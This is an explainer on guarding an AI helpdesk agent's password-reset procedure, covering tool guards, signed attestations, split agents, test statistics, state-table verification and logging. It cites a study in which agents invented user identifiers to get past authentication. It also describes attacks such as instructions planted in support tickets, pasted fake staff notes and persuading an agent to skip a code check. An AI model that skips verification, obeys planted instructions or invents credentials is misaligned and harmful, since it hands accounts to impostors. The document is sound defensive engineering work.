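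The checksum would change if someone replaced the agent's registered prompt, but not if an attacker planted instructions in a support ticket, because the ticket isn't part of the template. The restriction to one step has to protect against that attack.

The token also contains a hash of the sequence of steps so far. A server that accepted only hashes on an approved list would have the same problem as any list of permitted paths, because one retry of the code would produce a different hash. For a procedure with many valid paths, the server should decide based on which required steps have happened.

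The published evidence is limited. Goswami lists 12 threats, including an agent that skips a required approval, and reports that a prototype blocked every threatening request with less than two milliseconds of overhead. The paper leaves the full security and performance evaluation to a later publication.

### Authenticated Workflows

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes a design in which the service that completes a step signs a statement that the step is done, called an attestation. At each tool, an enforcement program verifies the caller's signature, looks up the policies that apply and refuses the call if a required attestation is missing. In the paper's example, a policy allows a data export only after a service has attested that the data was anonymised.

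This is closer to the signed proof described above. The verification service would attest that it checked the code, and reset_password would require that attestation, regardless of what the agent or its library reported. The policy must still require that the attestation is recent and names the right account.

Combining policies from different levels can only add restrictions. A call has to be on every level's list of permitted calls, a prohibition at any level holds at all of them, and the strictest limit applies. A helpdesk team therefore can't waive a check that the company requires. The system has no overrides, so administrators handle emergencies by creating groups that expire.

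Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases without blocking anything legitimate, and that it added less than a millisecond per call when the check didn't use a language model. Those cases come from only 18 variants of 11 attack patterns, repeated across different agent frameworks and configurations. The researchers chose the patterns themselves, and Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, a company with an interest in the subject. None of the patterns is described as a skipped or misordered step, although two involve chains of tools. The tests therefore support the claim that a tool can reject unauthorised calls quickly, but they provide little direct evidence about enforcing a sequence. They also don't measure how many tasks agents complete under these restrictions, which Kamath and colleagues measured for AGENT-C.

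All the security claims depend on every call going through the enforcement program. If an old version of the reset service stays online without it, an attacker can call that version without an attestation.

### A separate agent for authentication

An organisation can also divide the work so that the agent talking to an unverified customer has no reset tool. *Agent WARPP* (Mazzolenis and Zhang, 2025) describes such a system. One agent works out what the customer wants, a second verifies the customer's identity, and a third carries out the task only after verification succeeds. During verification, a fourth agent removes branches of the instructions that don't apply to the customer.

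In the reset example, the authentication agent would have only send_code and check_code. A customer could persuade it that the matter was urgent, but it would still have no way to change a password. That protection depends on what triggers the handover. The order rule holds if ordinary software hands over when check_code returns "correct". But if the authentication agent decides when the customer has proved their identity, an attacker can try to persuade it to hand over without a correct code.

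The split doesn't enforce the other rules. The last agent could reset a different account unless the software also passes on the verified account number and locks it. The agent could also reset the right account twice.

Mazzolenis and Zhang designed their system for reliability and place security outside the scope of their study. The system looks up the customer's data before authentication finishes, which saves time. This is acceptable only if none of the data reaches the customer before authentication succeeds.

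They compared three arrangements on five tasks in banking, air travel and healthcare. Each task had 50 simulated customers, and the agents ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of runs whose sequence of steps exactly matched the reference, averaged over the three models:

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Separate agents with shortened instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
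| Update an address | 73% | 89% | 97% |
| Withdraw retirement funds | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| Book a flight | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Cancel a flight | 59% | 94% | 86% |
| Process a hospital payment | 16% | 16% | 56% |

Separate agents did better than a single agent on four tasks. On the hospital payment task, which involved more than 15 tools and many branches, they helped only after the instructions were shortened. The benefit also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the reference in every retirement withdrawal when it worked as one agent, but in 76% of them when the task was split without shortening the instructions.

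Exact-match scoring can penalise harmless differences, and the results don't show how often the single agent acted before verifying the customer. The models date from 2024. The experiment suggests that dividing a procedure often helps agents follow it, but it doesn't show that dividing the procedure would stop an attacker.

### What if the fault lies behind the tool?

According to Meta, the recovery tool in the Instagram incident failed to compare the requester's email address with the one on the account. A guard that approved the call to the tool would not have detected this failure, because it happened in code the guard doesn't monitor.

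A guard can catch this kind of error if it makes the comparison itself. Before allowing a reset link, it could read the registered addresses and refuse any other destination. The comparison should use separately written code, since a function that relied on the same faulty software would repeat the mistake. Even then, the guard wouldn't help if attackers could reach the underlying software without using the assistant, as some developers claimed was possible at Instagram.

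Making the tool require a proof would cover that route, but this can fail in a similar way. If the verification service sends a code to the wrong address and signs a proof when the attacker enters the code, the reset still goes ahead, because a valid signature shows only which service issued the proof.

The best remedy is ordinary testing. An engineer can call the recovery tool directly with a mismatched address, without involving a language model, and see whether it blocks the request. Important accounts also justify comparing addresses in both the guard and the tool, provided that different people write the two checks.

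### What if a refusal leaves a reset half done?

Refusing a step before the password changes leaves the account as it was, but refusing one afterwards can leave an intruder logged in or the owner uninformed. Suppose the helpdesk required a code check less than ten minutes old for end_sessions as well as for the reset. If the check took place at 10:04, a reset at 10:13 would succeed, but end_sessions at 10:15 would fail.

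AGENT-C can prevent some of these dead ends because it checks whether the run can still finish properly. Under the earlier rule that end_sessions may run only once per case, a guard that checked only the next call's conditions would allow a second reset and then block the end_sessions that had to follow. AGENT-C would refuse the second reset. But its solver tests only what the rules permit, so it can't predict that the mail server will be down or that the model will stop early.

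Taking the follow-up steps away from the agent is more dependable. The reset tool could change the password, end the sessions and place a notice in a queue in one database operation that either succeeds completely or changes nothing. A separate program would then keep trying to send the notice until the mail service accepted it. The agent could no longer choose the order of the last two steps, but customers gain nothing from that choice.

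If the password reset succeeds but the connection fails before the agent learns of it, the agent will probably try again. The tool would reject the second attempt because the proof is single-use, and the agent might tell the customer that the reset had failed. Biometric Update recommends that an identical retry from the same caller return the original result without repeating the action, and suggests simulating a timeout to test this. The tool would store the outcome with the proof's serial number and, on a retry, return "done" without changing the password again.

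### Does a fixed procedure need an agent at all?

Once the tools enforce the order of steps, the account and the time limit, and one operation handles the follow-up, the agent has few decisions left. A web form could do the same job, as it already does on most websites, and it can't be persuaded to skip a step. For a customer who knows their username and can read their email, a form is enough, and using a language model instead adds cost and risk.

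The reason to use an agent is to help customers whom the form doesn't serve well. A customer may not know which of two accounts is locked, may have lost access to their email, or may mention the password halfway through a message about a missing delivery. An agent can work out what these customers need and explain why a code hasn't arrived. It can then start a fixed reset program, which sends the code, checks it and changes the password without giving the agent a choice of steps.

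None of these studies compares an agent with an ordinary form, so they can't show how many customers benefit from the conversation. The closest evidence is Mazzolenis and Zhang's experiment, where agents usually followed a procedure better when they had fewer options. That supports giving the agent a smaller role, but not necessarily removing it.

The choice depends mainly on who controls the tools and how much the procedure varies:

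| Situation | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| The steps rarely vary and a mistake is serious | A fixed program, which the agent can start but not rearrange |
| The organisation controls the tool, and several agents or programs can call it | A single-use proof that the tool verifies |
| The organisation can't change the tools, or a rule covers several systems | A guard on every call |
| Agents call services that belong to other teams or companies | Tokens or attestations that all parties can verify |
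| The procedure is long and has distinct stages | Separate agents, combined with a guard or proofs for security |

A helpdesk that runs its own account system should handle password resets with a fixed program that requires the proof. A guard is still useful for the rest of the conversation, where the agent may open orders, issue refunds or change addresses in a sequence that nobody can list in advance. The guard should especially cover the tool that adds recovery addresses, because the matching rule accepts any address added in an earlier conversation.

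## How much testing is enough when the model can always take a new path?

An agent that handles a password reset correctly today may skip the code check tomorrow, given the same request. Testers can run the agent many times and estimate how often it breaks a rule. Or they can assume it might make any call at any moment, and check that the guard and tools would block every forbidden sequence.

### What repeated runs show

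A common measure of consistency is pass^k ("pass hat k"), which *τ-bench* (2024) defined as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. If each run has a 95% chance of success, the chance that eight runs all succeed is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can keep the best of several drafts, but not a helpdesk, where a later success can't undo giving a password to a thief.

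To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times, counts the c successes and calculates C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. Here, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. After nine successes in ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.80. Squaring the observed success rate instead gives 0.81, and on average this shortcut overstates consistency. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only the single-run rate, often from one run per task.

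Multiplying probabilities is valid only if every run has the same independent chance of success. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an old result for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, where it succeeded in 61% of single runs but in all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. If every task had a 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of tasks, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared cause of success or failure across runs can only make pass^k higher than the single-run success rate to the power k, and recommends treating a large gap as a sign that the runs are not independent. So a tester should look at which scenarios fail as well as the average success rate.

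For a security rule, success means following the rule rather than completing the task, and k is the number of resets the helpdesk performs. If 99.9% of resets follow the rule and the helpdesk handles 1,000 a week, the chance of a week without a violation is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a tester runs the agent n times and sees no violation. If each run has a probability p of breaking a rule, a clean series has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

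(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Clean runs | Violation rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

"95% confidence" means that if the true violation rate were 1% or more, the chance of 300 clean runs would be less than 5%. The true rate could still be just under 1%, which would mean nearly 100 violations a month at a helpdesk that handles 10,000 resets a month.

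A single violation raises the number of runs needed to support a rate below 1% from about 300 to about 475. If the developers change the agent to fix the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent. In the AGENT-C experiments, an unguarded agent on Qwen3-32B took 333 seconds per task, so 30,000 consecutive runs would take about 116 days.

The calculation assumes that the monitor catches every violation and that each run gives the agent a chance to commit one. A run in which nobody asks for a reset adds no evidence. The calculation also assumes that the test runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the agent stays the same after testing, but these three assumptions often fail.

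Attackers look for requests that make the agent skip the check, so the violation rate among ordinary customers is almost useless for predicting the rate among attackers. If one phrasing in 100,000 works, 30,000 ordinary tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Test runs also tend to fail together. Suppose the 300 runs come from ten prompts, each repeated 30 times, and the wording of the prompt largely decides the result. The tester then has little more information than from ten independent runs, and ten runs without a failure support only an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

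A model update can change the behaviour of every run at once. If it does, earlier test results are no longer reliable evidence of how the agent behaves, no matter how many runs they cover.

### Choosing what to test

Because random requests rarely reach the unusual parts of a procedure, the tester should choose scenarios deliberately. The specification supplies a first list. The automata for the order and follow-up rules have nine transitions that change the state, and three traces cover them all:

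1. check, reset, end, check, reset, notify, check, reset, end, notify
2. check, reset, notify, end
3. reset, with no check

The long trace covers the case where a second reset happens before the agent has finished the follow-up to the first. A tester might not think of that case without the state table. Testers can run these traces directly through the monitor or guard, without a model. But the traces contain no account numbers, addresses or times, so they don't test the matching and freshness rules. Each rule therefore needs a test for every way of breaking it.

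Testing the agent is harder because the tester controls the customer and the tools but can't dictate the agent's calls. What the tester can do is create situations that give the agent a reason to break each rule:

| What happens during the run | A likely mistake | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The customer enters a wrong code and insists it was right | Resetting after a failed check | Order |
| check_code times out | Treating the missing answer as a success | Order |
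| After a check on account 5120, the customer says the locked account is 4417 | Resetting 4417 without a new check | Matching |
| The customer can't open the registered mailbox and offers another address | Sending the code there | Matching |
| The customer leaves for eleven minutes after the check | Relying on the expired check | Freshness |
| reset_password changes the password but returns an error | Resetting again on the same check | Freshness |
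| The customer leaves just after the reset | Closing the case without ending the sessions | Follow-up |
| notify_owner returns an error | Closing the case without a notice | Follow-up |

Each situation should appear with several kinds of customer, such as a patient one, an impatient one, one who claims to be an executive, and one who pastes in a fake staff note. That makes 32 scenarios. If each is run ten times and no run violates the sequence, the upper bound on the violation rate is just under 1% for this mix of scenarios, but 26% for any one scenario. The tester should add runs for the scenarios where a violation would do the most damage.

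### Searching for the wording that fails

TAI3, the program that Feng and colleagues built to find misunderstandings of honest users, automates part of this work in two stages.

First, a language model sorts the possible values of each tool argument into valid, invalid and underspecified groups, then divides those into smaller groups. For a month, 1 to 12 are valid, 13 is invalid, and "last month" is underspecified because it depends on the date. The model writes one simple request for each smaller group, so the tester can see which kinds of input the tests cover. In the reset example, the groups for the account argument might include an existing username, a username that doesn't exist, and "my work account" from a customer who has two.

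The second stage rewrites each request without changing what the user wants. One strategy has the user hesitate between two options, and another splits an amount across two sentences so that the agent has to add. A language model discards rewrites that change the meaning. A much smaller model then estimates how hard it is to recover the original intent from each remaining rewrite, and the program sends the hardest ones to the agent. The program stores strategies that caused errors and reuses them on other tools.

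Feng and colleagues tested TAI3 on 80 tools with 233 arguments, from finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. They measured the share of divisions in which it found at least one error within five attempts. They compared TAI3 with a simpler program that repeatedly revised its own requests, and TAI3 did better in all 45 combinations of subject, agent model and input type. The median gain was 5 percentage points. The largest was 19.5 points, for valid financial requests to GPT-4o-mini (61.0% against 41.5%).

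Small models could also find errors in stronger agents, including ones running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the search doesn't need a model as expensive as the agent's. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. They also aren't estimates of how often users would encounter an error, because the program searched for difficult wordings. For the same reason, the 3/n bound doesn't apply when such a search finds no errors.

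A tester could adapt the method to a security procedure by keeping the situation fixed, rewriting the customer's messages, and checking each run with the monitor. For example, messages in which the customer hesitates between accounts 5120 and 4417 would test the matching rule. This should find violations faster than random requests, but it can't show that no others exist.

### Checking every sequence of calls

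The alternative to sampling is to check how the guard would respond to any tool call, without predicting what the model will do. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) leaves the model's internal state out of the analysis and requires only that other software can intercept every tool call. The checker assumes that the model may make any call at any time, including a foolish or malicious one.

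For one account in the reset example, the guard has to track whether there is a usable check (one that meets the matching and freshness rules) and which follow-up steps the agent still has to complete. Together, these give eight states while the case is open. In the table, a number is the next state and a dash means no change.

| State | Usable check? | Still owed | Valid check | Check expires | Reset | End sessions | Notify owner | Close case |
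|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | no | nothing | 2 | – | refuse | – | – | closed |
| 2 | yes | nothing | – | 1 | 3 | – | – | closed |
| 3 | no | both | 4 | – | refuse | 5 | 7 | refuse |
| 4 | yes | both | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | refuse |
| 5 | no | notice | 6 | – | refuse | – | 1 | refuse |
| 6 | yes | notice | – | 5 | 3 | – | 2 | refuse |
| 7 | no | sessions | 8 | – | refuse | 1 | – | refuse |
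| 8 | yes | sessions | – | 7 | 3 | 2 | – | refuse |

The guard permits a reset only in states 2, 4, 6 and 8. The case starts in state 1, and only a valid check can move it from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one. Every reset moves the case to state 3, and every expiry also moves it to an odd-numbered state. So each reset that goes ahead has its own recent, valid check, however long the run is. The case can close only from states 1 and 2, when no required step is outstanding.

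These six columns allow more than 60 million sequences of ten events, and the 48 cells cover all of them, along with every longer sequence. A persuasive customer or a new model can change the agent's path through the table but can't add a cell to it.

For larger tables, a program called a model checker does the same work. It starts from the first state, tries every event, and repeats this for each new state until no new states appear. Suppose a programmer forgot to use up the check after a reset, so that a reset in state 2 led to state 4. The checker would report the shortest forbidden sequence, which is one check followed by two resets. Two accounts have 64 open states between them, because each can be in any of eight. Two are usually enough to expose an error that confuses one account with another.

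The checker should also test what happens when tools fail. If reset_password changes the password but its reply never arrives, a guard that waits for confirmation would stay in state 2 and permit another reset. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording a permitted call before the tool runs, so a single-use permission stays used even if the result is unknown. In the table, any attempted reset would lead to state 3, even if the tool then reported an error.

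A guard that refuses everything passes this safety check, so a second search should test whether honest customers can still finish. From every state in the table, some sequence leads to a properly closed case. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found a rule that failed this kind of test in their work on *NOMOS*, a system that turns written policies into a guard. A language model had translated "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two look-up tools that perform authentication. After simple checks on the rules and tool descriptions, the system repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural faults.

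### What the proof leaves out

The proof applies to the real system only if the guard's code matches the table and every call passes through the guard. A short script can check the code against the table by putting the actual guard into each state and trying each event. Even a perfect guard relies on information and software that the proof assumes are correct.

The proof doesn't cover faulty tools. The guard may correctly permit a reset of account 4417 while a bug in reset_password resets account 4471 instead. A tool could also send the reset link to the wrong address, as Meta says its recovery software did. The tools need ordinary tests of their own.

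The guard relies on records that may be false. If an attacker added an address to the account last week, the guard will treat that address as old and accept a code sent there. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which describes a language for writing agents' permissions, gives a similar example in which someone has compromised the company directory and the guard follows the wrong address that the directory returns.

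An agent can cause harm in conversation without making a forbidden call, for example by telling an impostor which identity detail was wrong. Sankar and colleagues found that, in customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lay in the agent's reply succeeded in 30.2% of runs with a guard and 41.0% of runs without one.

**Missing rules.** If the specification omits a requirement, checking every sequence won't reveal it.

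The proof also doesn't measure how many customers get help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a τ-bench study in which a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication or found other unsafe routes. AGENT-C had much better results, so not every guard has this problem, but the study is a good reason to keep testing the whole agent after proving the guard correct.

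### What researchers have proved so far

AgentVerify (2026) is probably the closest published match to the table above. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), AgentVerify treats the model as an unpredictable component inside a finite automaton and checks temporal-logic rules about memory, tool calls and human approval. Dantas and colleagues place it among the studies with a high risk of bias, a group that includes early work with limited evaluations and unquantified claims of effectiveness.

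In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) modelled a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. They used Alloy, a program that tries every sequence up to a chosen length. Without security policies, Alloy quickly found a sequence that emailed private details to an outsider. With the policies, it found no violation, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. This result covers only sequences within the chosen length, in a model of the tools rather than working software.

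Sankar and colleagues wrote their guard in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, and proved that the running code permits a call only if the call satisfies the written policy. A policy can require that something happened earlier, or has remained true since an earlier event, within a time limit. If data is missing or malformed, the guard refuses the call.

Five Qwen models were then tested on τ²-bench with and without the guard. The agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls across 28 runs without the guard, and none with it. When the guard also explained its refusals, task success was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% unguarded, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second benchmark, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the guarded agents had permission only to read data, and their success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. That test therefore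 overstates how well the guard would protect a usable agent.

*ToolGate* (2026) sketches a more general proof by induction. If the system starts in a safe state and every tool meets its written contract, every run the system permits is safe. The proof has the same form as the argument for the reset table and, like that argument, doesn't hold if a tool breaks its contract.

AgentProof checks a workflow's diagram before the workflow runs. Dantas and colleagues report that it found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows and that 55% failed a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second on diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes. However, it needs the diagram in advance, and an agent that chooses its own steps may not have one.

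A few researchers model the agent's choices. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) asks a language model what it would do in each situation it can reach, builds a map of the results, and calculates the probability that a safety property holds. This works for tasks where the best action depends only on the current situation. In a helpdesk conversation, the agent's next tool call may depend on every earlier message, so there are far too many situations to list.

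*ProbGuard* (2025) instead learns the probabilities from recorded runs. It groups the agent's situations into states, estimates how often one leads to another, and calculates the chance of staying out of the unsafe ones, so it can intervene before a violation. Dantas and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in simulated household agents and, in driving tests, gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. But because the estimates depend on the recorded runs, they may be wrong for a new attack or a new model. For a reset, ProbGuard could alert staff to a suspicious conversation, but it shouldn't decide whether to waive the check.

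According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions, and none of the 38 studies they reviewed demonstrates model checking on tasks with hundreds of actions. A password reset is easier to check than one might expect from those figures, because the size of its table depends on how many facts the guard tracks, not on how long the customer talks.

### What to log after release

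Monitoring covers the requests and attacks that the testers didn't think of. The log must contain every fact the rules use, along with enough information to find the cause of a violation:

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Case number and position in the trace | To detect missing or reordered entries |
| Time of each call and each result | To apply the ten-minute limit |
| Tool, account, address and the code's serial number | To apply the matching rule |
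| When the owner registered the address | To tell old addresses from new ones |
| Result, including errors and unknown outcomes | To tell a completed step from an attempted one |
| Origin of the call: agent, staff or another program | To find calls that didn't come from the agent |
| Guard's decision, and the rule behind any refusal | To spot attacks and excessive strictness |
| Versions of the model, prompt, tools and specification | To compare behaviour before and after a change |

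The log should leave out the new password and the digits of the code, since anyone who reads the log could misuse them. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* links each trace entry to its audit record with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if someone edits the record. Its traces include the calls that the guard refused.

Tracking refusals is useful because the guard stops the model's mistakes before they cause visible harm. If the guard blocks 2 premature resets per 1,000 cases one month and 20 the next, no account has been lost, but either the agent is behaving worse or someone is attacking it. Staff should also review a sample of refused cases to see whether honest customers are getting stuck.

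The organisation should also regularly compare its logs with the account database. Every password change made through the helpdesk should match a reset in a trace. A change without one means that someone has bypassed the guard, which the guard's own log can't show.

### When a change requires new tests

Which tests to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Guard and tools | Agent |
|---|---|---|
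| New model, or a new version of the same one | The proof still holds | Rerun all scenarios, including the search for difficult wordings |
| New prompt | The proof still holds | Rerun all scenarios |
| New tool, or new behaviour in an old one | Update the state table, repeat the exhaustive check and test the tool directly | Rerun scenarios that could involve the tool |
| New or revised rule | Repeat the exhaustive check and replay recorded runs | Rerun scenarios where the rule applies |

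NOMOS illustrates the first row. Yu and colleagues kept the same airline rules and replaced the agent's model, Gemma, with Llama-3.3-70B. The guard reduced the share of account-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% with Gemma, and from 86.9% to 7.1% with Llama. The guard remained effective with Llama, but the agents behaved quite differently. Llama made 413 account-changing calls without the guard and 28 with it, although it completed more tasks with the guard. The calls that still got through violated a separate reference version of the policy, so the generated rules probably had gaps.

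To compare two versions of an agent, testers should run the same scenarios several times on each and mark a scenario as passed only if every run conforms. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares such results with McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose result changed. Suppose that out of 200 scenarios, 12 pass only with the old version and three pass only with the new one. If the two versions were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. However, testers should investigate any new violation of a security rule without waiting for a statistically significant difference.

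Making a rule more permissive can unexpectedly break a task that used to work. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with two permissions, one to delete file B and one to delete file A, which the guard tries in that order. Someone extends the first permission to cover both files. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses up the extended permission and can no longer delete B, because the remaining permission covers only A.

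Their software can certify that a revision keeps every previously permitted sequence. Of 51 revisions the team wrote, it certified all 21 that did so and none of the other 30. This guarantee covers usefulness but not security. For example, a revision that allowed two password resets per code check would keep every old sequence, but it would also let the next person at a shared computer change the password again.
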